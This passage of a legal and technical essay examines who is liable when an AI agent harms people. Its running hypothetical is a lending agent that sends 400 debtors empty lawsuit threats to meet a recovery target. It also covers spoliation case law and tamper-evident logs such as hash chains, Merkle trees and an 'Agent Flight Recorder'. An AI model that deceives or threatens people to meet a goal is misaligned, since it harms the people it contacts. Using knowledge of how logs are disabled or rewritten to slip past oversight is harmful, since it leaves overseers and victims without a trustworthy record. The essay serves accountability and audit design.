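| Actual authority | Liable if the target and settings reasonably covered legal threats; a standing ban on them would help | Liable personally for ordering threats the manager knew to be empty |
| Apparent authority | Probably has to honour offers sent from its own email system | Little effect, since the debtors were dealing with the lender |
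| Ratification | Risks adopting the threats by keeping the proceeds after learning of them | Approving the threats afterwards is evidence of knowledge, but they were not sent in the manager's name |
| Employer's liability | Uncertain, because a program is not an employee | None, because the manager is not the employer |
| Negligent supervision | Liable if it ignored a foreseeable risk, whether or not anyone ordered the threats | Liable only for the manager's own carelessness, if the manager owed the debtors a duty |
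| Imputed knowledge | Probably counts as knowing what the manager learned at work; unread data in the agent's files is disputed | Does not acquire the lender's knowledge in this way |

### The excuse that California removed

California's AB 316, which added section 1714.46 to the state's Civil Code and took effect on 1 January 2026, deals directly with the Air Canada argument. A defendant who "developed, modified, or used" AI that allegedly harmed the plaintiff may not argue that the AI caused the harm autonomously. Under subsection (c), reproduced in FindLaw's *California Code, Civil Code* (2026), the defendant may still raise any other affirmative defence, including evidence about causation or foreseeability, and may offer evidence of comparative fault, meaning other people's share of the blame.

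The law does not seem to have been needed yet, since the Senate committee knew of no defendant who had used the autonomy defence successfully. One of the bill's sponsors, the Organization for Social Media Safety, did not want to spend decades waiting for courts to reject the defence while large companies tried out new theories. The bill's author said that closing it off would make companies vet AI products more carefully before using them. Another supporter, the California Initiative for Technology and Democracy, called the bill a small step that did not lighten the plaintiff's burden of proof.

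Two business groups, TechNet and the California Chamber of Commerce, said they understood the bill's aim but worried that courts might read it as excluding any evidence about an AI system, even evidence relevant to causation, foreseeability or the fault of others. The committee replied that defendants could still present relevant evidence. Its June 2025 summary of the bill mentions no clause to that effect, but subsection (c) of the final law lists the same three subjects the groups had named, so it looks like a concession to them.

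A lender whose agent threatens debtors can no longer argue that the agent decided on the threats by itself. It can still argue that nobody could have foreseen the threats, that a debtor lost nothing because of them, or that the provider had changed the model the week before. Saying that nobody could have foreseen the threats sounds much like saying that the agent acted on its own, but it requires facts about what the lender could have expected, such as test results or a year of messages without a single threat.

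A lender with a clean history would therefore want to show its logs to the court. If the agent had bluffed about lawsuits before, the same logs would lose it the case. Without logs, the debtors, who generally have to prove negligence, might have little evidence of it, though courts can penalise a party for destroying evidence it had a duty to keep. AB 316 removes an excuse that had never worked, but a firm may still have this reason to keep no record.

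The manager "used" the AI by typing the target, so the bar seems to apply to the manager too. But subsection (c) lets the manager blame the lender's settings and the lender blame the manager. The section also refers only to harm to a "plaintiff", so it appears not to apply to criminal prosecutions.

### Where a denial still pays

Some laws impose liability regardless of what the defendant knew or intended. If the debtors can rely on such a law against false threats, they need the messages, which they have, and proof that the lender had no plan to sue. They would not have to show who asked for the threats, or that anyone did. The lender's best denial would then be that it might well have sued, and the relevant records would be its lawyers' files, not the agent's log.

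Intent and knowledge matter again when the debtors want punitive damages, which courts generally reserve for malicious or reckless conduct, or when a prosecutor considers a fraud charge. *Operational Agency* (Mukherjee and Chang, 2026) describes two car crashes that led to criminal charges against the driver. After a fatal 2018 crash involving a self-driving Uber test car, prosecutors found "no basis for criminal liability for the Uber corporation" but charged the safety driver, who pleaded guilty to endangerment in 2023. The same year, a Tesla driver whose car had been steering with Autopilot pleaded no contest to vehicular manslaughter.

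Mukherjee and Chang read this as blame falling on the nearest human, however little control that person had. But federal investigators found that the Uber driver's inattention was the probable cause of the crash, so the driver was not simply a scapegoat. The cases still complicate the idea that an AI agent protects the individual. An agent protects people whose only connection to the act is a goal they set earlier. A person whose job was to watch the machine may be worse off, because failing to watch it is an offence even if they gave no instruction.

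Firms can exploit this. *Agents Aren't Agents* warns that providers can make users approve an agent's actions after the fact, which turns a harmful outcome into the user's own decision. A lender could do the same to its manager with an approval button. If the manager has to click through 400 messages in two minutes, the log will contain 400 approvals, and a court may take them at face value. The log should also show when the manager clicked and what was on the screen, which would be the manager's best defence. So a manager with nothing to hide may need a more detailed log than the lender would choose to keep.

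The last gap concerns harm that nobody can trace to one agent. Srinivasan, a law student writing for the *Berkeley Technology Law Journal*'s website, describes an agent built by one company that hands part of a task to a second company's agent, which calls on a third company's agent. No human picked the combination. If the harm comes from how the agents interact, and nobody recorded what passed between them, a plaintiff can hardly show which agent caused it. Srinivasan objects that AB 316 does not specify which of the three companies loses the autonomy defence. Its wording removes the defence from all three, but subsection (c) lets each blame the other two.

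The debtors are better placed than that, because they at least know that the lender sent the messages. Missing hand-over records would hurt them mainly in a claim against the software companies. Someone in Shambaugh's position has a harder problem, because all the doctrines above require a named defendant.

### Can switching off the log count as knowledge?

A defendant who arranges not to know something may still count as knowing it. The leading American case on wilful blindness is *Global-Tech Appliances v. SEB*, a patent dispute that the Supreme Court decided in 2011. A company had copied a rival's deep fryer and then had a lawyer check for patents without telling him about the copying. The court held that a wilfully blind defendant must believe that a fact is highly probable and take deliberate actions to avoid learning of it. Carelessness and recklessness are not enough.

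The test is narrower than the everyday idea. Dictators in the wiggle-room experiment who did not click the button would meet neither part of it. They faced even odds that their choice would hurt the other player, which is not a high probability, and not clicking is hardly a deliberate action.

If the lender's manager turns logging off before the agent has sent anything, the manager has no particular fact to be blind to, only a general sense that agents sometimes misbehave. If three debtors have already complained about threats and the manager turns logging off that afternoon, the first condition looks easy to meet. If logging was off by default and nobody ever changed it, the case on the second condition would be weak, because nobody took any action. A manager might also have turned logging off to save money or to protect the debtors' privacy, and a court would have to decide whether to believe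 that explanation.

Switching off a log is a poor fit for wilful blindness, which concerns what defendants avoid learning themselves, because it mostly keeps information from other people. A manager who reads the threats on screen and then disables the log already knows about them and is hiding evidence. A manager who turns off the agent's alerts, stops the daily summary and tells staff not to forward complaints fits much better, even if the agent still keeps a full log that nobody opens. Anyone trying to prove wilful blindness should therefore look first at the alerts and summaries. The most useful record may be the settings history, which shows who switched off what and how soon after the first complaint.

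### What a company knows

A court first has to decide whose knowledge counts as the lender's. Under the identification doctrine, associated with English law, only the knowledge of the people who direct the company counts, and a collections manager may be too junior. Some American courts have used a broader idea, collective knowledge, which adds together what different employees know. Suppose the manager knows that honest reminders never get near 60%, a clerk has read the complaints, and the lawyers know that no lawsuits are planned. Under this approach, a court could treat the lender as knowing all of this even if no single employee did.

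Perrier (2025), in *Operationalising Extended Cognition*, argues that a company's data and software should count as well, and that its knowledge of a fact depends on how quickly and reliably it could find the fact out. He turns this into a formula. For a given way of finding out, let *T* be the expected time it takes and *τ* a reference time that suits the context. The score is

*s* = (1 − *ε*) / (1 + *T*/*τ*)

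where *ε* is the chance of error. A search can fail by missing the right documents, by having an AI misstate them, or by a faulty check at the end. If these errors are independent, the chance of avoiding all of them is the product of the chances of avoiding each one, and *ε* is 1 minus that product. The company's score for a fact is the score of its best available method, and it counts as knowing the fact if this reaches a threshold, which can vary with the stakes.

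Suppose a lender keeps copies of the agent's messages, and searching them for legal threats takes one minute. The search misses 5% of cases, the final check goes wrong 2% of the time, and no AI summary is involved. With a reference time of one hour, the score is (0.95 × 0.98) / (1 + 1/60), or about 0.92. If the lender instead keeps no copies and staff would have to spend 40 hours phoning debtors, the score falls to about 0.02 with the same error rates. With a threshold of 0.8, only the lender that keeps copies counts as knowing about the threats.

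Under the formula alone, a company can know less by keeping fewer records. Perrier wants to avoid that result, so he treats passing up a cheap and reliable check, disabling a search index known to hold incriminating material, or arranging systems so that the check never runs as evidence of wilful blindness. He also suggests that a bank could be liable for what a good fraud detector would have found if it saved money by not installing one when its competitors had. Extending "available" to logs that a firm could have switched on at little cost would close much of the gap, but the formula would then measure what the company should have been able to know, which is closer to negligence.

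The formula also leaves out half of the *Global-Tech* test, which is whether anyone at the lender thought the threats likely. It measures only how easily the lender could have found out about them. The outcome also depends on thresholds that have not yet been set. Perrier's simulation of two invented firms, with 62 made-up documents, illustrates the idea but does not test it. The incriminating documents realistically use euphemisms such as "market harmony" for price fixing, which a keyword search would probably miss but a search by meaning could find.

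### Proposed repairs

Mukherjee and Chang think existing doctrines leave an "accountability chasm", because an AI agent puts a decision-maker that nobody can sue between the human and the harm. Their remedy, operational agency, treats features of the AI as evidence about the people who built and used it. The goal it pursues is evidence of what they intended, the outcomes it can predict are evidence of what they could have foreseen, and its safeguards are evidence of how much care they took. A causal graph connects the developers, deployers, users and programs so a court can divide the blame among the people involved.

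In the lender's case, a target with no limits would suggest recklessness or negligence more than a specific intent to deceive. If the agent had marked its own drafts as legally risky, the lender could hardly say that the risk was unforeseeable. Mukherjee and Chang judge the safeguards by Judge Learned Hand's formula, under which leaving out a precaution is negligent if the precaution would have cost less than the probability of harm times the size of the loss. Suppose a rule against legal threats costs $100 in staff time, and without it there is a 5% chance of threats that cost the debtors $20,000 in all. The expected loss is $1,000, so the lender should have had the rule.

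This is a sensible way to organise evidence, and it would stop the manager from using a vaguely worded goal to deny responsibility. But Mukherjee and Chang go too far when they suggest that developers who train a model on data reflecting known risks cannot later claim ignorance of those risks. Data drawn from much of the internet covers almost every risk that anyone has written about, so nearly everything would become foreseeable. They concede that courts would have to work out the limits.

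The larger weakness is that the method works only if the records already exist. The target and the safeguards may survive in the settings, but the agent's own warnings survive only if somebody logged them. A lender that expected a court to use its agent's risk scores as evidence that it foresaw the harm would have a new reason not to store them. *Agents Aren't Agents* predicts that providers under pressure from liability may discard logs, or split their systems between countries and companies so that nobody holds the full record.

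Lee (2025), in *AI Agents' Shadow Principals*, calls the companies that design and sell AI agents "shadow principals" because they keep influencing what an agent does, extensively and out of sight, while it supposedly acts for its user. Agency law has no good way to handle these companies, and Lee would adapt its tools rather than abandon them. If the lender's agent bluffed because its maker had trained it to persist no matter what, it would be unfair to put all the blame on the manager.

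But bringing in the provider also gives the lender and the manager someone else to blame, which subsection (c) already allows in California. Kolt's suggestion would limit this blame-shifting by dividing liability according to who could have prevented the harm and who has the resources to repair it. He would judge the ability to prevent harm partly by each party's access to information about the agent and its power to change the agent. The lender could have forbidden legal threats in its settings, and the provider could have tested how its agent behaves when given steep targets. The manager might have been able to do neither, depending on who controlled the settings.

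Two proposals address the missing records. Yao would include logging in the standard of care for developers, so that selling an agent whose actions nobody can reconstruct could itself be negligent. Srinivasan wants regulators to require a record at every handover between agents, showing which agent acted, what instructions it received, what it produced and who built it. As one way to allocate liability, Srinivasan suggests presuming that the developer of the coordinating agent is mainly responsible unless it can prove otherwise. That developer would then have a reason to keep logs, because it could not rebut the presumption without them. The lender and its manager would have no such reason unless a similar presumption applied to them.

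## What courts do when the record is missing

In an American civil lawsuit, each side can demand relevant documents from the other before trial, a process called discovery. The 400 debtors could ask for the manager's instructions, the agent's settings and any log of what the agent did. If the lender has these records, it generally has to hand them over, even if they are embarrassing. If it doesn't have them, the court will want to know why.

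### When the duty to preserve begins

Under American law, a party's duty to preserve evidence starts when it expects a lawsuit or reasonably should expect one. Before then, it has no general duty to keep records in case someone sues. Once the duty starts, the party must keep anything it knows, or should know, is relevant. Companies usually send their staff a litigation hold, a notice to stop deleting records. Losing or destroying evidence in breach of the duty is called spoliation.

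Parties often dispute when the duty to keep records began. Delaware's Court of Chancery, which hears many corporate disputes, had to decide this in May 2026 in *In re World Wrestling Entertainment, Inc. Merger Litigation* (Laster, 2026). WWE shareholders alleged that the company's controlling owner, Vince McMahon, had steered a merger to a friend who offered him a job and help with a federal investigation. In June 2022, WWE had issued a hold about sexual misconduct allegations against McMahon, and in January 2023 it had issued another about the sale. The defendants argued that they had no duty to keep messages about the sale until the second hold.

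Laster disagreed. The lost messages probably dealt with the allegations and the sale together, so the first hold already covered many of them. Merger lawsuits are also so common that sophisticated people expect them, and by 31 August 2022 McMahon's plans were risky enough to make a lawsuit foreseeable. The duty to preserve messages can therefore begin months before anyone sends a hold notice.

A company that is about to sue someone expects litigation, and the lender's agent told 400 people that the lender was about to sue them. If the lender deleted the agent's log a week later, it could say that it had expected no lawsuit, but it would then be admitting that the threats were empty, which is what the debtors need to prove. It might do better to argue that it had expected only a dispute about unpaid debts, in which the log would not have mattered.

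### What the rules punish

In federal courts, Rule 37(e) of the Federal Rules of Civil Procedure governs lost electronic records. It applies only if a party should have preserved the information, lost it by failing to take reasonable steps, and cannot restore or replace it from another source. If the loss harmed the other side, the judge can order measures no stronger than needed to repair the harm.

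An adverse inference is a conclusion that the missing evidence would have hurt the party that failed to keep it. For electronic records, the federal rule allows this inference only if the party meant to deprive its opponent of the information, which Allman (2024) calls "specific intent" in *Rule 37(e)(2)(B) Intent to Deprive*. Before December 2015, several federal appeals courts accepted negligence as sufficient in some circumstances. The current rule ended that practice for electronic records but did not change the law on physical evidence, according to *Rule 37(e)* (2015). In some courts, a firm may therefore fare worse for carelessly shredding a paper file than for carelessly deleting the same file from a server.

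Delaware's version of the rule also allows an adverse inference for recklessness, which mattered in the WWE case. After the first hold, McMahon and several colleagues used Signal, a messaging app that can delete messages automatically. On the day the Justice Department asked WWE for information about McMahon, Nick Khan, then one of the company's two chief executives, set a chat with McMahon to delete messages after one hour. Khan also encouraged others to use Signal. He once wrote its name backwards, as "Langis", and told a lawyer he had no idea why.

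The messages were gone, but a forensic examination of McMahon's devices recovered the history of the deletion settings, which had changed at important moments in the sale. Laster found that the users had been at least reckless and did not need to decide whether they had intended to destroy evidence. The defendants pointed out that the case had already produced a huge number of documents, but Laster thought that people who delete selectively probably delete the most revealing messages.

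As a sanction, Laster presumed five facts, including that the offer of legal help had influenced McMahon's decisions about the merger. The defendants can rebut these presumptions at trial, but only with clear and convincing evidence, a higher standard than the usual "more likely than not".

The table applies these rules to the lender's log. The entries are inferences, and much would depend on the judge.

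| What happened to the log | Federal court | Delaware |
|---|---|---|
| Nobody switched it on | Usually no sanction | Usually no sanction |
| A 30-day schedule deleted it before a dispute was foreseeable | Usually no sanction | Usually no sanction |
| The schedule kept running after a debtor's lawyer wrote | Repair of any harm, but no adverse inference without intent | Repair of any harm, and an adverse inference if the lender was reckless |
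| The manager deleted it to keep it from the debtors | Adverse inference, or even defeat without a trial | The same |
| The manager deleted it, but the provider had a full copy | No sanction under this rule, since nothing is lost | The same |

The first two rows leave a large gap. A court can punish a party for losing information it should have kept, but if nobody switched on logging, there was no log to lose. It is less clear how this applies to data that exist only for a moment, as an agent's working data may. In 2007 a federal court in California ordered TorrentSpy, a file-search website, to start keeping server data that had passed only through temporary memory, but declined to punish the site for not keeping it earlier. A similar order could make the lender log its agent's future messages, but it could not recover a record of the 400 threats.

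### The chief executive and the chatbot

A recent Delaware case involved deleted conversations with an AI. In 2021 Krafton, a South Korean games publisher, bought Unknown Worlds, the studio behind the game *Subnautica*. It paid $500 million and promised a further payment (an earnout) of up to $250 million, at $3.12 for each dollar of revenue above $69.8 million. The founders, Charlie Cleveland and Max McGuire, and the studio's head, Ted Gill, kept control of operations, including launch dates, and Krafton could dismiss them only for cause.

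*Fortis Advisors, LLC v. Krafton, Inc* (Will, 2026) describes how Krafton tried to escape the deal. In spring 2025 its finance team forecast that *Subnautica 2* would trigger an earnout of $191.8 million, or $242.2 million in the best case. In its own analysis, Krafton valued the studio at about $93.5 million. The chief executive, Changhan Kim, feared that paying would make him look like a "pushover".

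On 2 June Maria Park, Krafton's head of corporate development, warned Kim on Slack, a workplace messaging service. Firing the three for cause would probably not cancel the earnout, she wrote, and might expose the company to a lawsuit. (A law-firm summary, Dhanawade, Favia and Stanger, in *How a Buyer's AI Conversations Sank Its Earnout Avoidance Strategy*, attributes the warning to Krafton's legal team, but the message quoted in the opinion was Park's.)

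Kim then consulted ChatGPT, which also answered that the earnout would be difficult to cancel. At ChatGPT's suggestion, he set up a task force called "Project X" to negotiate a deal on the earnout or take over the studio. ChatGPT also produced a strategy in case the negotiations failed, advising Krafton to tell fans that it was protecting the game's quality, to lock down the studio's access to Steam, the largest online shop for its PC games, and to prepare a legal defence. For that defence, it suggested logging all communications, among other steps.

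Krafton followed most of this advice within a month. On 27 June its head of strategy, Richard Yoon, wrote to Kim that it might be easier "to just do a takeover". Kim replied, "Set a date." On 1 July Krafton dismissed Cleveland, McGuire and Gill. The only reason it gave was that they planned to release the game too early.

At trial Kim admitted deleting relevant ChatGPT conversations, including the one about cancelling the earnout. The deletions did not help him much, because he had told Park on Slack what ChatGPT had answered and had shared the strategy document with Yoon. Will compared the document with what Krafton later did. Krafton had by then dropped its original reason for the dismissals and argued that the founders had secretly half-retired and that all three had taken company data. Will found that these new reasons were pretexts, because Krafton had long known about the founders'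 smaller roles and the three had copied the data to protect the studio.

On 16 March 2026, Will reinstated Gill and ordered Krafton to restore his access to Steam. She also extended the earnout deadline by 258 days, the time Gill had been out of his job. Will did not reinstate the founders, because Gill alone could exercise the control the contract promised.

The opinion mentions the deleted chats in a footnote and imposes no sanction for them. Krafton maintained that Kim had created them before litigation was reasonably foreseeable, according to *The CEO's Chatbot History At Trial* (Levine and Medina, 2026). That is hard to believe of the chat about cancelling the earnout, because Park had warned Kim about a lawsuit before Kim turned to ChatGPT. Krafton in turn accused the other side of spoliation. On the day of the dismissals, Cleveland had suggested that McGuire and Gill check their company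 ChatGPT accounts for anything incriminating.

According to both law-firm articles, the deletions were likely to matter in the second phase of the case, which was to deal with damages. But the parties settled by the start of July (Zwiezen, 2026, *The Big Subnautica 2 Legal Drama Has Finally Been Settled*), so the court is unlikely ever to rule on the deletions.

ChatGPT only gave advice in this case, and people carried it out. Kim had to write to Park and Yoon to get anything done, and that left copies of his messages outside his control. If an agent had drafted the plan, locked the Steam account and posted the announcement to fans, Kim would have had less reason to write to anybody. Steam's operator might still have had a record of the lockout, but probably not of the reason for it.

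### When the chats survive

A party can withhold some records it still has. Attorney-client privilege protects confidential communications between clients and lawyers about legal advice. The work product doctrine protects material prepared for litigation, usually by lawyers or people working for them. In *United States of America v. Bradley Heppner*, Rakoff (2026) held that neither covered a defendant's conversations with a public AI tool. This appeared to be the first American ruling on the question.

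Prosecutors accused Bradley Heppner, an executive, of defrauding investors of more than $150 million. He pleaded not guilty. After learning he was the target of the investigation, he used Anthropic's chatbot Claude to prepare reports on his possible defence. When the FBI searched his home, it seized about 31 documents recording these exchanges.

Rakoff gave three reasons for refusing the privilege. The first, that Claude is not a lawyer, was enough on its own. The chats were also not confidential, because Anthropic told users in its privacy policy that it collected their inputs and Claude's outputs, used them for training and might disclose them to third parties, including regulators. Finally, Heppner had not used Claude to get legal advice, which Claude disclaims giving. Rakoff called this point closer, because Heppner said he had meant to discuss the results with his lawyers. Sending his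 lawyers the documents afterwards could not make the documents privileged.

The work product claim failed because Heppner had acted on his own initiative and the documents did not reflect his lawyers' strategy at the time. Rakoff wrote that if the lawyers had told Heppner to use Claude, it might arguably have counted as their agent for purposes of privilege. A business contract that barred training on the conversations or disclosing them would weaken the argument that they were not confidential, but it would not remove the objection that a chatbot is not a lawyer.

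Other courts have been more protective of work product. Levine and Medina describe a Michigan ruling, issued the same day Rakoff announced his decision in court, which treated ChatGPT as a tool and not a person, so using it did not disclose anything to an adversary. A Texas business court took a similar view in June 2026. A Colorado court protected the AI chats of someone who had no lawyer, but required strict contract terms before anyone could put confidential case documents into an AI tool.

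None of these rulings would help the lender's manager, because the manager wrote "Lift recovery to 60%" as an ordinary business instruction, not to prepare for a lawsuit.

### Keep more, create less

Lawyers now give clients two kinds of advice about AI records, and Levine and Medina give both in one article. The first is to keep more records once a dispute is foreseeable. Litigation holds should mention AI tools and tell staff to save their prompts, the answers and any standing instructions. They should also tell staff to turn off automatic deletion and temporary chats, and to disclose any personal AI accounts they used. Lawyers should ask early which tools people use and how long each one keeps data, because some consumer services delete temporary chats after 30 days. For an agent, a sensible hold would also cover tool calls, approvals and the history of its settings.

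Before a dispute, clients should create less. Levine and Medina tell executives to think twice before asking an AI about legally risky decisions, and suggest involving a lawyer or using temporary chats when no duty to preserve applies. They propose that company lawyers warn their bosses: "Imagine being deposed on your chat logs." Dhanawade and colleagues recommend an appropriate retention policy for AI chats, as for other communications without privilege. Such a policy normally includes a date for deleting them. (Users cannot always count on deletion, since a court in The New York Times's copyright case ordered OpenAI to keep ChatGPT logs that it would otherwise have deleted.)

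The two kinds of advice don't conflict, because one applies before a lawsuit is foreseeable and the other after. Honest people have reasons to follow both. An executive who asks a chatbot whether the company really has to pay a bill may only want to understand the contract, but if the company later refuses to pay, the question can look like the start of a scheme. A manager who wants deniability can also lawfully follow the same advice.

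Agents make it harder for people to limit the records they create. Kim could have chosen not to ask ChatGPT anything, but anyone who uses an agent has to give it some instruction. The manager can then only keep the instruction vague, as "Lift recovery to 60%" is, or make sure the system does not store it.

### Whether penalties changed behaviour

Many of Google's internal chats were deleted after 24 hours unless employees turned the history on. In a group of antitrust cases over its app store, Google let employees under a litigation hold decide which chats to save. In March 2023 a federal judge, James Donato, found that Google had failed in its duty to preserve them. He ordered the company to pay some of its opponents' legal costs and later allowed the jury to infer that the lost chats would have hurt its case. The jury found against Google that December.

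In 2024 and 2025, two other federal judges criticised the same practice in cases about Google's search and advertising businesses. Both ruled largely against Google but imposed no sanction for the chats, since they had found it liable on other evidence. The same thing happened in Krafton's case. A company may escape a penalty for deleting messages because it has already lost on the surviving evidence.

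In early 2023, while the app-store judge was considering sanctions, Google stopped letting employees under a legal hold switch off their chat history. But The New York Times reported in 2024 that some employees had responded by setting up a WhatsApp group, outside the company's official system.

American financial regulators penalize that kind of move directly. Securities firms have to keep their business messages for a set period whether or not anyone is likely to sue. So a firm breaks the rules if its bankers discuss business on private phones and it doesn't keep the messages, even if they are harmless. In December 2021 JPMorgan paid $200 million to the Securities and Exchange Commission and the Commodity Futures Trading Commission over such "off-channel" messages. By early 2025 the two agencies had fined more than 100 firms a total of over $3 billion.

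Morgan Stanley also penalised individual employees by docking their pay, in a few cases by more than $1 million, the Financial Times reported in 2023. Individual penalties matter because a manager who deletes a log may care little about a fine that the employer pays. The total in fines does not measure how much behaviour changed, because many of the later cases concerned messages sent years earlier. Bankers who are afraid to text can also phone instead, and America's general record-keeping rules for brokers do not require them to record every call.

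Court cases are also poor evidence of deterrence, because people who obeyed the rules seldom appear in them. But they do show that some people take the risk even after being warned. The WWE executives changed their Signal settings after receiving a hold. In another Delaware case, reported in *Chancery Imposes Penalties for Intentional Spoliation Coupled with Forgeries and Lies* (2026), people deleted evidence on a "vast scale" at about the time their opponents asked for it. The court drew adverse inferences and made the offenders pay legal fees.

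The existing rules probably deter some deletion once a dispute is expected, especially by companies whose lawyers are watching, but they give companies little reason to create a record. Sanctions over deleted chats may even encourage firms to keep no log, because a firm without one cannot be caught deleting it. A law that requires the record, like the one for securities firms, does discourage this. If such a law covered the lender's agent, the debtors could show that the lender had broken the rules without proving what the missing log contained or why it was missing. Without such a law, the safest option for the manager is to turn off logging before the agent sends its first message.

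## How a tamper-evident agent log works and what it leaves out

Suppose the lender does keep a log from the first message. If the log is an ordinary file, an administrator can edit it, so the debtors have little reason to trust it. The lender could also edit it later to shift the blame onto an honest manager. A tamper-evident log lets other people detect that someone has edited, deleted or reordered entries, though it does not prevent those changes.

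### Hashes and chains

A hash function turns any data into a short string of fixed length, called a hash. The same data always gives the same hash, and even the smallest change gives a completely different one. With SHA-256, a widely used hash function, the hash of "hello" begins with 2cf24dba and the hash of "Hello" begins with 185f8db3. Nobody knows a practical way to find two texts with the same SHA-256 hash, so the hash can be used to identify the text.

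Each entry in a hash chain contains the hash of the previous entry. The table shows how the lender's log might look, with invented hashes shortened to four characters.

| Entry | Content | Hash of previous entry | Hash of this entry |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 09:02. Manager sets the goal "Lift recovery to 60%" | None | 4b1d |
| 2 | 09:05. Screening flags the draft as a legal threat, and the manager dismisses the warning | 4b1d | 7c3e |
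| 3 | 09:06. Manager approves the batch | 7c3e | d920 |
| 4 | 09:07. Agent sends 400 messages | d920 | 15fa |

Suppose someone later changes entry 2 to "Screening raises no objection". The hash of entry 2 is now e05a, but entry 3 still contains 7c3e. Anyone who recomputes the hashes will find the mismatch.

A more careful editor would put e05a into entry 3. That changes the hash of entry 3, so the editor has to change entry 4 as well. The chain is then consistent again, and its last hash is, say, 6d47. The debtors can detect this only if somebody outside the lender wrote down the old last hash, 15fa. *aiAuthZ* (2026), a proposed system for controlling what agents may do, has the same limit. An administrator can rewrite its entire log undetected unless an outside copy of the latest hash exists.

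*NovaFabric* (2026) credits the idea of linking hashes to Stuart Haber and Scott Stornetta, who used it to put reliable dates on documents. In 1999 Bruce Schneier and John Kelsey adapted it to logs on a machine that an intruder might take over. In their scheme, the machine computes a new secret key for each entry from the previous key, which it then erases. An intruder who breaks in at 09:07 finds only the current key and cannot forge the entry from 09:05. A second, trusted machine keeps the first key and can use it to check every entry. This protects a lender from intruders, but it doesn't protect debtors if the lender runs both machines.

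### Merkle trees and published roots

To check one entry against the last hash of a chain, a debtor also needs every later entry, and those may concern hundreds of other people. A Merkle tree lets the debtor check an entry without seeing the later ones. The software hashes each entry, joins the hashes in pairs and hashes each pair, then repeats the pairing and hashing until a single hash, the root, remains. If one hash is left over, the software pairs it with a copy of itself. With 100 entries, the levels contain 100, 50, 25, 13, 7, 4, 2 and 1 hashes.

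A debtor can check one entry with only that entry and a partner hash for each of the seven steps up to the root, which total 224 bytes with SHA-256. The debtor recomputes the path and compares the result with the root, without seeing the other 99 entries.

Scott Crosby and Dan Wallach developed efficient trees of this kind for logs in 2009. *Right to History* (2026) reports that they needed a proof of only about 3 KB for a log of 80 million events. Certificate Transparency, a set of public logs of the digital certificates that identify websites, now uses the same structure.

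The root still has to go somewhere the lender cannot change it, such as an auditor, a timestamping service, a public log or a blockchain. This step is called anchoring. It can also guard against a fork, in which the lender keeps two versions of the log and shows them to different people, but only if the lender's roots appear in one agreed place. Each version is internally consistent, so someone who sees only one cannot detect the fork. A timestamp alone may not help, since a dishonest lender could get both versions timestamped and produce whichever suited it.

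### The Agent Flight Recorder

*Agent Flight Recorder* (Bindschaedler, Botha and Siebenbrunner, 2026) combines these techniques in a prototype for AI agents. The recorder intercepts each tool call and stores an event with eight fields. The right-hand column applies these fields to the lender.

| Field | What it contains | Lender's example |
|---|---|---|
| Intent | The action the model proposed | Send this text to this debtor |
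| Policy evaluation | Automatic checks, their verdicts and the version of the rules | A warning about a legal threat |
| Human approval | Who approved, when, and the prompt on the screen | The manager, at 09:06 |
| Execution | The exact command that ran | The email as sent |
| Effects | What changed, including errors | Delivery, or a bounced message |
| Context provenance | Documents and tool outputs the agent used, and whether the system was live | The list of overdue accounts |
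| Code provenance | Hashes of the agent's software and add-ons | The version running that morning |
| Delegation provenance | Which agent requested the action, a link to its log and the limits it set | The main agent's request to a drafting helper |

The "intent" field contains the model's proposed tool call, so it would not help much in establishing what the manager intended. None of the eight fields is reserved for the user's instruction, so a lender that adopted this format would have to add "Lift recovery to 60%" itself. The recorder also leaves out the model's written reasoning, which Bengio and colleagues wanted to keep. Bindschaedler and colleagues exclude it because it varies between models and versions, it raises privacy and intellectual property concerns, and providers may forbid customers to log it. If the lender's agent had considered a polite reminder but never tried to send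 it, the log would not show this.

The recorder links the events in a hash chain and also groups them into batches, called epochs, each with its own Merkle tree. It then chains the batches together:

*R*ₜ = H(*M*ₜ ‖ *R*ₜ₋₁)

Here H is the hash function, *M*ₜ is the Merkle root of batch *t*, and ‖ joins two strings end to end. The first batch has no earlier root, so the recorder uses 32 zero bytes instead. Only *R*ₜ and a link to the previous root go onto a public blockchain. If the lender deleted a whole batch, the next root would no longer fit the one before it.

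The blockchain is useful mainly when the parties have not agreed on whom to trust. Bindschaedler and colleagues accept that write-once storage is enough for a company's internal audits, and that a timestamping service may be cheaper for two firms that chose an auditor in advance. The 400 debtors never agreed on whom to trust, so the blockchain could help them. But it contains no messages, so they would still need the lender to hand over the entries and the proofs.

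The lender may be willing to reveal only some entries, so the recorder encrypts each event's content with a separate key. It derives a key for each batch from one master secret, and then a key for each event from the batch key and the event's identifier. An auditor looking into three events gets three keys, decrypts those events and checks that their contents match the hashes in the log. These keys can't be used to open other events. But if a court orders the lender to hand over a batch key, the auditor can open every event in that batch.

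The lender can also make the encrypted messages permanently unreadable by destroying the keys. The chain still verifies, and basic details such as the time and the tool's name remain readable. A firm may do this to protect the debtors' privacy, but if it does so after a lawsuit becomes foreseeable, it risks the penalties for spoliation. An anchored hash would still prove that the messages had existed.

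The full system took a median of 48 microseconds and 512 bytes to record each event. Anchoring 100,000 events in batches of 100 would cost $6,885 on Ethereum, a large public blockchain, or about $2.30 on a low-cost network built on top of it. These prices combine measured computing use with assumed fees. If each of the lender's 400 messages produced five events, recording them would take about a tenth of a second and 1 MB of storage, and anchoring them on the cheaper network would cost about five cents.

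The researchers also tried editing, deleting, reordering and forking a log of 10,000 events, each at ten positions. The hash chain alone caught 90% of the edits and deletions. It missed changes to the final entry, because no later entry contained its hash. The Merkle trees caught those changes, but only anchoring exposed the forks. The full system caught every attack and raised no false alarms. These results are roughly what the mathematics predicts, so the test mostly shows that the software works as designed.

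Separate fields also made the log easier to search. In a simulated attack, a text search for automatic policy checks returned 79 events, only one of which was relevant, a precision of 0.013. A text search for delegated actions had a precision of 0.077. Searching the matching fields instead gave a precision of 1.0 for both queries. The researchers wrote the queries and planted the failures themselves, so an investigator working with an unfamiliar log should expect lower precision.

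The main workloads were synthetic. The only real agent activity in the tests was 38 events from five coding tasks, which the researchers used to check the speed.

### From an account to a person

The four-entry log above names the manager, but a computer records only an account or a key. *AI Identity* (Otsuka, Toyoda and Leung, 2026) cites a survey in which only 21.9% of organisations treated agents as having their own identities. Another 45.6% ran them on shared keys, and the rest let agents use credentials made for people. If the whole collections department shares a key, the manager can say that a colleague gave the instruction, and a hash chain can't disprove it.

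An agent identifier gives each agent its own name. *OpenID Connect for Agents (OIDC-A) 1.0* (2025), a proposed extension of a common login system, includes a sample digital token for "agent_instance_789". The token identifies the user who delegated the task and gives its purpose as email management. It permits the agent to read email, draft email and view a calendar, but not to send email, so a mail server that enforced this token would have blocked the lender's threats.

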